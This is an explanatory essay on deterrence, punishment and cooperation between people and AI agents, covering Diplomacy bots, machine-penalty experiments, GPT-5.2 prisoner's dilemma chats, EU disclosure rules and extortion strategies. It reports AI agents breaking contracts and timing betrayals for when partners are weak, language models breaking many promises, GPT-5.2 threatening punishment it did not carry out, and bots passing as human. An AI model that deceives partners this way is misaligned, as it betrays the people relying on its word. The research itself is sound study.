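Someone known to back down whenever carrying out a threat would hurt them cannot use the threat to deter anyone. People partly avoid this problem because others know that an angry person may take revenge even at a loss. A designer can achieve something similar by giving a program a rule it must follow even when doing so loses points. Older computer games did this crudely. Commentators on Cicero mentioned Civilization, whose computer opponents had fixed instructions to retaliate heavily. Such a rule deters only those who know about it from experience, an announcement they believe or the program's code.

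*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) tested such rules in Diplomacy games played entirely by AI agents. Two agents could agree on a peace contract for the next turn, promising not to attack each other's units or centres, or on the exact orders each would give. Agents that could negotiate and kept their promises won up to 2.5 times as often as similar agents that could not communicate.

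The researchers then introduced agents that could break their contracts. A "conditional deviator" assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for its best reply. If that move broke the contract, the deviator played it. These deviators won two to three times as often as the agents that always kept their contracts.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Under the milder one, an agent refused to make any more agreements with a player that had broken a contract with it. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, and in some groups removed it. The tougher "sanctioning agents" also used their own moves to harm the deviator. Such an agent normally chooses the action that gives it the best chance of winning, V_i. After player j breaks a contract with it, it instead chooses the action with the highest value of

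V_i − αV_j

for the rest of the game, where V_j is the deviator's chance of winning. The researchers set α to 1.

In an invented example, a victim can choose between two moves. The first gives the victim and the deviator a 20 per cent chance of winning each, and the second gives the victim 17 per cent and the deviator 10. An ordinary planner chooses the first. A sanctioning agent subtracts α times the deviator's chance from its own. With α = 1, it values the first move at 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 and the second at 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.07, so it gives up three percentage points to reduce the deviator's chance by ten. At this α, it accepts any loss smaller than the harm it does to the deviator. A higher α would make it accept larger losses to do the same harm.

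When most of the players were sanctioning agents, conditional deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did. The deviators still went on breaking contracts, because their one-turn calculation ignored the punishment. To see what an opponent would do if it could learn from the sanctions, the researchers built a "learned deviator", which kept its contracts until the immediate gain exceeded one threshold and a measure of how strongly others could retaliate fell below another. They tested many pairs of thresholds against six sanctioning agents, with more than 40,000 games for each pair, and kept the most successful pair.

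The best learned deviator kept 99.8 per cent of its peace contracts and 99.7 per cent of its detailed ones. Games in which it broke a peace contract lasted 101 turns on average, and it first broke one on turn 82 on average. It won 53 per cent of these games. Across all games, it won only 1.7 per cent more often than a sanctioning agent with peace contracts, and 1.0 per cent more often with detailed contracts. If every game had a single winner, the larger advantage would mean winning about 14.5 per cent of games instead of 14.25.

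These results are the best evidence for the argument's first premise, because the opponent that had adapted to the sanctions almost stopped breaking its promises. But the deterrent failed when the learned deviator waited until its partners were too weak to do much about a betrayal, much as people defect when they know they are in the last round.

Sanctioning put the agents that did it at a disadvantage, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium. Agents that continued to learn might stop sanctioning if the disadvantage proved too large. An agent that stopped while the others continued would avoid the disadvantage and still be protected, as long as nobody could tell it apart from them. Commentators attributed the same free-riding to Cicero. A recognised agent could not rely on the others' sanctions for protection, so it has more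 reason to keep punishing.

### Punishing the wrong player

Kramár and colleagues' agents had access to the terms of each contract and could see every order, so they could always tell who had broken a promise. An agent that negotiates in ordinary language has to interpret what its partner promised. If it gets this wrong, it may punish a partner who did nothing wrong.

In the Cicero games, people were very bad at spotting lies. Experts reviewed 1,868 messages that people had received, including 289 that the recipients thought were lies. The experts agreed that only five of those 289 were lies, and found seven other lies that the recipients had believed. An agent that acted on suspicions like these would punish an innocent player 98 per cent of the time.

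Wongkamjan and colleagues' program for detecting broken commitments did better. Of about 4,800 messages that experts also checked, it flagged 39, and the experts confirmed 20 of them. A player who retaliated over every flagged message would still be wrong almost half the time. Some of the errors came from conditional promises. In one game, Italy told Turkey that it would retreat to Budapest if Turkey drove its unit out of Serbia. The program wrongly classified this as a promise to move to Serbia, and recorded a broken commitment when Italy did not go there.

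Mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because keeping a promise no longer guarantees safety. If a victim retaliates after a share r of stabs and wrongly punishes a share f of loyal partners, stabbing is better than staying loyal by

G − (r − f)C.

With G = 2, C = 5 and r = 0.6, a stab loses one point on average if the victim never punishes loyal partners by mistake. If the victim also punishes 20 per cent of loyal partners, stabbing and staying loyal have the same average result, so the threat of retaliation no longer gives players a reason to stay loyal.

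Permanent punishment is especially risky in a long game. Take the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with two grim-trigger players who get 30 points a round while they cooperate and 17 once they stop. Let e be the chance in each round that one of them wrongly concludes that the other has defected, after which both defect for good. The expected total V then satisfies

V = 30 + δ[(1 − e)V + e × 17/(1 − δ)].

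In a game expected to last 50 rounds (δ = 0.98), cooperation without errors earns 1,500 points and constant defection earns 850. With a 5 per cent chance of error per round, grim trigger earns about 1,038, so errors remove more than two thirds of the benefit of cooperating. A rule that punishes for a few rounds and then forgives would lose less to errors, but it would also deter opponents less.

### Language models and broken promises

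The premise that an AI will rarely accept a loss to punish others applies to planners like Cicero's, but not necessarily to language models that choose their own moves. *When Agents Lie* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, in games with a limited number of rounds, GPT-4 defected permanently after a single bad experience with its partner, as a grim-trigger player does. Opponents who knew this would have good reason not to cheat GPT-4 early in a game, but a single misunderstanding could end cooperation with it.

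In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy and send each other messages. Each model keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, which gives it some means of holding a betrayal against another player. Of four models that each played France in eight games, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2 per cent, and Kimi K2 the largest, 51.2 per cent.

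Not all of these broken promises were betrayals. Two copies of GPT-4o identified the promises and judged whether the model had kept them in its next orders, counting a failure to act as a broken promise. The models also had trouble with the rules, and in the main benchmark the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of models' orders as invalid. The four models broke 66 to 76 per cent of their promises to support another player's unit, which requires a precise order, but only 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral, which a model can often keep by doing nothing.

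One experiment by Duffy and colleagues shows how a language model's hostility can change, though they did not measure whether the victims retaliated. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played the other six powers. Sincere apologies and lies both improved relations noticeably more than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. If a model's hostility fades after an apology, an attacker might be able to betray it and then avoid retaliation by apologising. But the experiment recorded only Mistral Small's ratings of Turkey, not whether it then stopped attacking.

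*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading language models readily break public promises when it benefits them. Its games last only one round, so the models faced no retaliation. The results therefore cannot show whether a known threat of retaliation would have made the models more honest.

### Driverless cars at crossings

Driverless cars face a similar problem, because other road users expect them to give way. Adam Millard-Ball analysed this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. The payoffs below are invented, with the pedestrian's listed first.

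| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 1, −1 | −200, −50 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The car should stop if the pedestrian is sure to cross, and the pedestrian should wait if the car is sure to keep going. When the car keeps going with probability r, crossing is worth (1 − r) − 200r to the pedestrian, which is positive only if r is below about 0.5 per cent. So even a small risk that a driver is drunk, distracted or reckless is enough to keep people on the kerb. Careful drivers benefit from this caution, just as forgiving Diplomacy players benefit from the vengeful ones.

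Millard-Ball argued that pedestrians will be able to step out in front of driverless cars with impunity because the cars will avoid risk. He thought this could help make cities friendlier to pedestrians, but could also slow the cars so much in urban traffic that fewer people would want to use them.

This happens sooner if pedestrians can recognise driverless cars. Suppose 1 per cent of human drivers fail to stop and driverless cars always do. If the two kinds look the same, pedestrians should wait for every car until just over half of the traffic is driverless, when the average risk that a car won't stop falls below 0.5 per cent. If driverless cars are easy to recognise, pedestrians can step in front of the first one and still wait for human drivers.

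Manufacturers can make the cars more assertive, for example by having them edge forward instead of waiting for a clear gap. This works while people are unsure whether the car will stop. But no manufacturer can let a car hit someone to make the threat believable, and once pedestrians learn that it always brakes in the end, they can ignore the edging. The bots that threatened to give away their centres did not follow through either.

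Where stepping into traffic is illegal, the police could instead fine the pedestrian later, if the driverless car's owner gives them the recording from its cameras. If a fine is as bad for the pedestrian as losing 20 points in the table, crossing leaves them worse off on average once more than one crossing in 20 leads to a fine. The car can then stop every time, because the threat of a fine deters pedestrians even if they know it will stop.

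## Cooperation with a partner known to be an AI

Several experiments with two-player laboratory games have found that people cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine. Researchers call this drop the machine penalty, and it ranges from about 40 percentage points in one game to nothing detectable in others. Experimenters can isolate the effect of the AI label in these games by keeping the partner the same and changing only what people are told about it. That was not possible in the Diplomacy games with Cicero. People who knew that bots were playing lied to Cicero more often than to one another, but some of that difference may have arisen because Cicero also played differently from a person.

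### True and false labels

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 698 people recruited through the online labour market Mechanical Turk. Each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner, either another person or S++, a learning program that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers correctly told about half of the participants whether their partner was a person or a program, and told the rest the opposite.

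| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was S++** | 160 people, about 51% | 188 people, about 41% |
| **Partner was a person** | 170 people, about 46% | 180 people, about 36% |

The percentages in the table are estimates of how often people in each group cooperated. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues plot the four groups round by round but give averages only by actual partner, which were 46 per cent with S++ and 41 per cent with people. They estimate that the bot label lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points. The percentages in the table are based on the assumption that this drop was the same with both kinds of partner.

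Varying the partner's real identity and its stated identity independently separates the effect of how a partner behaves from the effect of what people believe it to be. S++ gets about 5 points more cooperation than a person does when people have been told the same thing about both, as the comparison within each column shows. The comparison within each row shows that labelling the same kind of partner a bot lowers cooperation by 10 points. An experiment with only truthful labels would have compared 41 per cent for a known bot with 46 per cent for a known human. Bots would have seemed slightly worse partners, even though S++ was the better partner and the label more than cancelled its advantage.

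Part of the 10 points may come from S++ itself, because it adapts to its partner. It compares its earnings with an "aspiration level", a payoff per round that starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation. If it earns less, it tries other strategies, and as the level falls it becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation. The level fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot. The label may therefore have led people to defect, making S++ less cooperative and giving people more reason to defect.

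The first three rounds are easier to interpret because the researchers could compare people whose partners had made the same moves. In round one, the label made no significant difference to cooperation. In rounds two and three, people cooperated less with a supposed bot, whether their partner had so far cooperated or defected.

Even with experience, people who thought they were playing with a bot cooperated less than people who thought the same kind of partner was human. By the end of the 50 rounds, people did cooperate with a known bot about as much as with a known human, because cooperation with human partners had declined while S++ kept it steady. The researchers also told 190 other participants that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as human, but these participants behaved much like those who had not received the advice.

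### Messages from an unidentified bot

The participants in that experiment could not talk to their partners. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues had already tested S#, a version of S++ that could exchange messages, in *Cooperating with Machines* (2017). S# chooses among simple strategies, each of which it can put into words as a plan. Before each round it could send phrases from a fixed list of 19 types, including proposals, praise and threats. It also took its partner's latest proposal into account when choosing a strategy.

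In the last of three studies, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma and two other repeated games with S# or with each other. Without messages, people seldom established cooperation with either kind of partner. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* also notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot talk to them.

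These results show that a bot can talk people into cooperating when they don't know whether it is human. They do not show how people respond to an AI label, because the computer interface hid who the partner was and many participants could not tell S# from a person. People might give less weight to the same message if they knew it came from a machine.

S# usually did what it said it would, which gave it an advantage over many of the human players. Pairs of S# cooperated considerably more than pairs of people did. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to two human habits. Many people defected after cooperation was well established, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizable share broke some of their promises. The researchers estimate that without these habits, pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S#.

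### One-shot games

In a repeated game, people may defect against a machine because they are unsure how it will respond in later rounds. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) ruled out this motive by using only one-shot games. In nine online experiments, nearly 2,000 people each played one game, knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI agent. The agent cooperated as often as people had in the same role. In the first set of experiments, the researchers told participants that the agent was being developed to reason much as humans do.

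The clearest results come from the Trust game. The first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The researchers also used the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In their version of Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 points each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets only 50.

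| Game | Expected a human / an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human / an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. People cooperated significantly less with the AI in three of the five roles, all of which let them gain by defecting against a partner who cooperated. Cooperation did not differ significantly in the other two roles, Stag Hunt and the first player in Trust, where a person who expects cooperation does best by cooperating too.

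The Stag Hunt result also counts against the idea that people mainly want to beat the machine. In that game, defecting against a cooperating AI puts a player 50 points ahead of it but earns the player 50 points less than cooperating would, and few people chose to do it.

The evidence from the Trust game is much stronger than the rest. For the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, both p-values would be just above the conventional 5 per cent threshold, so neither result would be statistically significant. In later experiments with different descriptions of the AI, people again exploited it in the Trust game, but the effect in Chicken was weaker.

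The last experiment used a new game in which the second player could help the first only by taking a risk, and could not earn more by doing so. The first player could then split the gains equally or take everything. When the second player had taken the risk, 43 per cent of people split the gains with a human partner and 22 per cent with an AI. Those who took everything from an AI reported feeling less guilty than those who took everything from a person.

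These participants came from an American online labour market. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, again as one-shot games, and compared the results with the earlier American data.

| Game | Japan: with a human / an AI | United States: with a human / an AI |
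|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 66% / 56% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% / 42% | 49% / 36% |

The researchers found no significant machine penalty in Japan, though they could not rule out a modest one. Among second players in the Trust game and people in the prisoner's dilemma who expected cooperation, taken together, 69 per cent cooperated with a human and 61 per cent with an AI. The same analysis better supports the narrower claim that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States. Japanese participants who exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

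### Talking to GPT-5.2

People can ask a current language model what it intends to do. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Anwar and Georgalos report an experiment in which 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the payoffs and the 0.8 continuation probability used earlier. Most played with GPT-5.2, and the rest played with one another.

| Partner | Chat | How often people cooperated |
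|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 84.7% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76.3% |

A single conversation before a game was associated with 35 percentage points more cooperation, and talking again before every round added almost nothing. When both sides could chat before every round, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person.

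People's own rates of cooperation with the AI and with another person differed by 8.4 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and by 3 points in the last three games. The gap was larger for mutual cooperation, which occurred in 83.2 per cent of rounds with the AI and 69.0 per cent with another person. But that measure also depends on the partner's behaviour, and GPT-5.2 seldom defected first. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people prefer to cooperate with an AI. It suggests that the AI label did not reduce cooperation much, if at all, among people who could talk to the AI.

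A single chat with the AI gave people much more information than the label did, including how it said it would respond to them. Before a game, 98 per cent of GPT-5.2's statements contained a recognisable rule for the whole game, most often tit-for-tat, and 95.5 per cent contained a threat to punish defection. When people talked to each other, their messages had a median length of two words, and only 3 per cent of their statements contained such a rule.

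GPT-5.2 also followed a rule like this when it had no chat in which to announce it. Its choices fitted tit-for-tat about 90 per cent of the time, according to a statistical model that estimates how common each strategy is. Steady cooperation earns more than constant defection against such a partner, yet an estimated 40 per cent of the people in this treatment always defected. Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of these games, and the person was almost always the first to defect. Even in the last three games, people cooperated only 55 per cent of the time. With one chat before each game, the estimated share of people who always defected fell to 2 per cent.

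People also seem to have used different strategies with the two kinds of partner when they could chat before every round. The model classified 40 per cent of those playing with another person as tit-for-tat players and none of those playing with the AI, a statistically significant difference. The most common strategy with the AI was unconditional cooperation, also at 40 per cent, but this share was not significantly different from the share with a human partner. These people might not have kept cooperating with an AI that cheated them, because only rounds that follow a defection distinguish unconditional cooperation from tit-for-tat, and such rounds made up just 16 per cent of this treatment.

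Anwar and Georgalos also compared what the players said with what they did. Players who promised to cooperate if their partner did so kept that promise 94 to 98 per cent of the time. Players who threatened to punish defection carried out the threat in only half of the 108 cases where their partner then defected. This figure combines people's threats with the AI's, but it mostly describes the AI, because threats appeared in 64.1 per cent of GPT-5.2's statements in this treatment and in 1.6 per cent of people's. It is therefore weak evidence that people bluff. GPT-5.2 almost always punished defection when there was no chat. When it talked before every round, it seems to have been less willing to retaliate than it claimed, and a person who noticed this could have exploited it.

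The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it cannot show whether chat raises cooperation more with an AI than with a person, or that chat removed a machine penalty. The researchers ran the treatment without chat and the human pairs in Birmingham, but ran the two treatments in which people chatted with GPT-5.2 in Lancaster. Differences between the two groups of participants could therefore explain some of the gap between 49 and 84 per cent, and could also affect the comparison between human and AI partners. Chat times also differed, with 180 seconds for a single chat with the AI and 120 seconds for each of the repeated ones.

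In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperate with an AI but do not trust it as they trust one another. That version covered only the 126 people who chatted with GPT-5.2, and took its human comparison from Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment. In the last three games, people cooperated with the AI about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent or more between people in the earlier experiment. After Anwar and Georgalos ran their own human pairs, they could no longer detect a difference in those games.

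According to the October version, the two experiments are hard to compare because a player's move registered wrongly one time in ten in Dvorak and Fehrler's games. With these errors, cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance of a grim-trigger partner is at least 40 per cent, instead of the 27 per cent calculated earlier. These errors also make it hard to compare the results without chat, where people cooperated 26 per cent of the time in the older study and 49 per cent of the time with GPT-5.2.

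### Three explanations of the machine penalty

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to defect. They might instead expect machines to cooperate, but feel less guilty about exploiting a machine than a person. Or they might be unsure what strategy the machine follows, including how it would respond if they cooperated or defected. These explanations lead to different predictions about when people will cooperate less with an AI than with a person.

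| Situation | If people expect defection | If people feel less guilt | If people are unsure of the strategy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | Less | Same | Less | No significant difference |
| Trust, second player | Same | Less | Same | Much less |
| Repeated game, first round | Less | Less | Less | No significant difference |
| Repeated game, rounds two and three | Less | Less | Less | Less |
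| Repeated game, AI explains its strategy | Same, if people believe it | Less | Same, if people believe it | No less |

Pessimistic expectations do not explain the results of the one-shot games well. The penalty was largest for the AI when the participant was the second player in the Trust game, who already knows that the AI has cooperated. The participants' predictions also count against this explanation. With about 100 people in each group, a real difference of 10 points in expectations could have gone undetected, but it would not explain why people who expected cooperation still treated the AI worse. Among those who expected cooperation in the American prisoner's dilemma, 71 per cent cooperated with a human and 54 per cent with an AI.

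Expectations matter more in repeated games, where people also have to predict how their partner will respond to their moves. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found no significant difference in the first round, which counts against the idea that people expect a bot to open by defecting. People may still expect a bot to cooperate at first but doubt that it will return a favour or forgive a mistake. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did not ask participants about these beliefs, and neither did Anwar and Georgalos, who suggest measuring them in future experiments.

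A lack of guilt about exploiting an AI explains the one-shot results best. It predicts less cooperation with an AI only where people can gain at its expense, which is what Karpus and colleagues found. It also fits the comparison between countries, since the Japanese participants felt guiltier about exploiting an AI and exploited it less. But the researchers asked about guilt only after participants had seen the outcome, and only people who had exploited their partner could say how that felt. Those who would have felt worst about cheating a person may have cooperated and so be missing from the comparison. People may also have adjusted their feelings to justify what they had done.

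If guilt matters, people should treat a machine better when its earnings go to a person. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) tested this with 1,198 participants. People showed much more concern for the machine's payoff, and reciprocated more, when they knew a human would receive it than when they knew nobody would. Karpus and colleagues had told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. People may feel more guilt about exploiting an identifiable person than an institution. This could matter for AI agents that bargain or trade for someone, if the other side knows that cheating the agent will cost its owner money.

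Guilt explains behavior in repeated games less well. If people just cared less about a machine's losses, they would be expected to exploit GPT-5.2 more than other people, even after talking to it. However, players who cheat a partner who retaliates also lose points, so even people who felt no guilt had good reason to cooperate. People could therefore exploit an AI in a single game but cooperate with the same AI over many rounds.

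Uncertainty about the machine's strategy could explain why one conversation made such a difference. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed much less than what people knew about it, and people who expect tit-for-tat have reason to cooperate. But the chats also contained proposals to cooperate, promises and reasoning about payoffs, and any of these might have helped. The long games with S++ fit this explanation less well, since 50 rounds should have given people time to learn how it behaved. But S++ changed its strategy as it learned, which would have made it harder to predict.

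Uncertainty also cannot explain the second player's behavior in the Trust game, because that player's decision ends the game. Knowing a machine's strategy does not always make people cooperate with it either. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with language-model agents and played ten rounds, each with a new partner. They knew whether each partner was a human or a machine. Agents designed to act fairly got about as much cooperation from people as human partners did. Selfish agents got significantly less, and so did agents that almost always cooperated, which people could exploit without consequences because their partner changed every round.

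The evidence therefore favours guilt as an explanation for one-shot games and leaves the question open for repeated ones. An experiment could help answer it by extending Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' design. People would play with the same program under a true or false label, with or without an explanation of its strategy. If uncertainty causes the penalty, the explanation should remove most of the gap in cooperation between the labels. If the gap stays the same, people would seem to be reacting to the machine itself.

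### The cost of disclosure

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026. This part of the Act does not require the provider to reveal the system's past conduct or strategy.

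Disclosing that a player is an AI reduces its earnings if people respond as they did to S++. Under the earlier payoffs, an AI that always cooperates earns 30 points when its partner cooperates and nothing otherwise. If disclosure lowers the partner's cooperation from 51 to 41 per cent, the AI's average falls by about a fifth, from 15.3 to 12.3 points a round. The partner may also earn less. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, people who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more, although this may partly be because people cooperate more with partners who treat them well.

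The loss could be smaller for customer-service assistants and chatbots, the systems people meet most often under this rule, because they can talk, as GPT-5.2 could, and many deal with the same customer repeatedly. The experiments suggest a larger risk for an AI that meets a stranger once and has to trust them to return a favour. If the difference between Japan and the United States holds outside these games, the risk also varies between countries.

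Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might sometimes prefer to let machines pass as human if this improves cooperation. They compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen to hide them from the jury. But a machine cannot ask for permission in each conversation, because the question would reveal what it is. People would have to agree on a general policy beforehand.

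Leaving bots unlabelled could also harm people who have nothing to do with AI. In the experiment with false labels, people cooperated less with a human partner they believed was a bot. If many bots go unlabelled, people may begin to suspect everyone they meet online, and Karpus and colleagues warn that they could then treat other humans more exploitatively. Reliable labels limit this loss of cooperation to actual bots.

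Besides labeling its agent as an AI, a provider could have the agent explain at the start that it will cooperate as long as the other side does, and what it will do if the other side stops. Advising people to treat the bot S++ like a human did not make them cooperate more with it, but people cooperated much more with GPT-5.2 when it could tell them how it would respond to their moves. Such an explanation would help only if the agent then did what it said.

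## Punishing an AI: whether people do it and whom it reaches

People have more reason to believe an AI agent's promise if the agent loses something by breaking it. They can stop cooperating with an agent that cheats them, turn down its offers, or give up some of their own money to reduce its earnings. These punishments discourage further cheating only if people know which player cheated, and if the agent changes its behavior in response to the loss or someone changes it.

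### Three ways an AI can be unaccountable

People cannot hold an AI accountable if they cannot trace its actions to it. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which participants could delegate decisions to ChatGPT. They delegated 41 per cent of the time when their partners could not find out who had decided. In that condition, a partner who received a mean offer could not tell whether it came from the person or from ChatGPT. Players harmed by Cicero likewise could not recognise it in the next league game.

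An AI may also keep behaving the same way however much others punish it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models played a public goods game, in which each player chooses how much to contribute to a shared fund. After seeing the contributions, the players could pay to penalise one another. This option raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in a comparable experiment with people, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among the language models. From the start, the models tended to punish whoever's contribution stood out most, and those punished more in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next. Not every language model is this unresponsive, since GPT-5.2 almost always answered defection with defection when it played without chat.

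In one treatment of their experiment, von Schenk and colleagues told participants that nobody would receive the machine's earnings, so punishing the machine by reducing its score took no money from anyone.

A label or a name solves only the problem of tracing. The language models in the public goods game could see what the others had contributed, but punishment still did not make them contribute more. Von Schenk's participants knew their partner was a machine, but they still had nobody to take money from. The other two problems can also occur separately. When people refuse to deal with a program that never learns, its owner may still lose money. A program in training may learn to avoid losing points even if nobody would have been paid for them.

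### How extortion works

If punishment cannot change how a player behaves, its partner has to adapt to it or do without cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how a player can exploit this. With an extortionate strategy, player X forces the two players' average scores into a fixed relation, whatever player Y does:

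s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P).

Here s_X and s_Y are X's and Y's average scores per round, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ (chi) is a number greater than 1 that X chooses. With χ = 3, X's gain above P is three times Y's.

Suppose each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. X can then enforce χ = 3 by remembering only the previous round. In the table, a player's gain is its score minus 1, and the last column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

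| Previous round | Scores (X, Y) | X's gain minus 3 × Y's gain | X's chance of cooperating next | Change in X's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 9/13 | −4/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 0 | −13/13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/13 | +7/13 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the number in the last column is one thirteenth of the number in the middle column. X's rate of cooperation must stay between 0 and 1, so over a long game the changes in the last column average zero. The middle column must then average zero too, so X's average gain is three times Y's.

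If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points and Y averages (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91, so they gain 2.73 and 0.91 over the 1 point each gets when both defect. If Y cooperates at random in half the rounds, the averages fall to 2.56 and 1.52, but X still gains three times as much as Y. If Y always defects, X does the same and both get 1.

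Y therefore earns most by cooperating in every round, although X then gets more than the 3 points that mutual cooperation would bring. According to Press and Dyson, a player who simply moves towards whatever earns more will give in. A player who understands what X is doing may refuse. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) explains that Y then has to choose between accepting a small share and lowering both scores. Refusing can raise Y's score later if it persuades X to offer better terms. If X is a program that cannot change, refusing just loses Y up to 0.91 points a round.

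### Two experiments with computer extortioners

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested such strategies on 60 students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs, without knowing how long the game would last or whether the opponent was a person. Two programs were extortionate, one strongly (χ = 3) and one mildly (χ = 1.5), and the other two were generous. A generous program also ties the two scores together, but it starts by cooperating and its average score never exceeds its partner's.

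The extortioners outscored the people they played with but earned less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged 19.2 euro cents a round, while the strongly generous program averaged 23.7. People cooperated with extortioners in 34 per cent of rounds and with generous programs in 68 per cent. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated.

Cooperating 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard this as a form of costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. But some may have been reciprocating out of habit, without meaning to punish anyone. Across all four programs, participants cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent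 after it had defected, and an extortioner defects often.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that people needed longer to learn that cooperating benefited them, and that knowing they faced a computer might change how they reacted. They tested Hilbe's strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs on 256 students at Zhejiang University in China. Some games lasted at least 60 rounds and others at least 500. The researchers told half of the students beforehand that they would play with "a fixed computer program", and told the rest only that they would have a fixed opponent.

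| | Hilbe and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, long game with a known computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 60 | 500 |
| What people knew about the opponent | Nothing | It was a fixed computer program |
| People's cooperation with extortionate / generous programs | 34% / 68% (strong and mild versions together) | 68% / 65% |
| Score of strongly extortionate / strongly generous program | 19.2 / 23.7 cents | 2.94 / 2.26 points |

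In Wang's long game, in which people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program earned 30 per cent more than the generous one. Over the last 60 rounds it averaged 3.13 points, more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. The fixed relation between the players' scores implies that the people who faced it averaged about 1.65 points, compared with 2.75 for those who faced the generous program.

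This comparison does not isolate the effect of the computer label, because Wang's game was also more than eight times as long. The two groups of students came from different countries, and Wang's team gave its students pen and paper to record every round, which may have helped them work out how the program behaved. The four combinations within Wang's own experiment are more informative.

| | Students knew it was a computer | Students did not know |
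|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference | Generous program earned more |
| 500 rounds | Extortioner earned more | Generous program earned more |

Extortion beat generosity only when the game was long and people knew that they were facing a computer. People who knew this increased their cooperation with the extortioner from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100, while those who did not know cooperated less over the 500 rounds. This knowledge therefore seems to have mattered in the long game, although each group had only 32 people.

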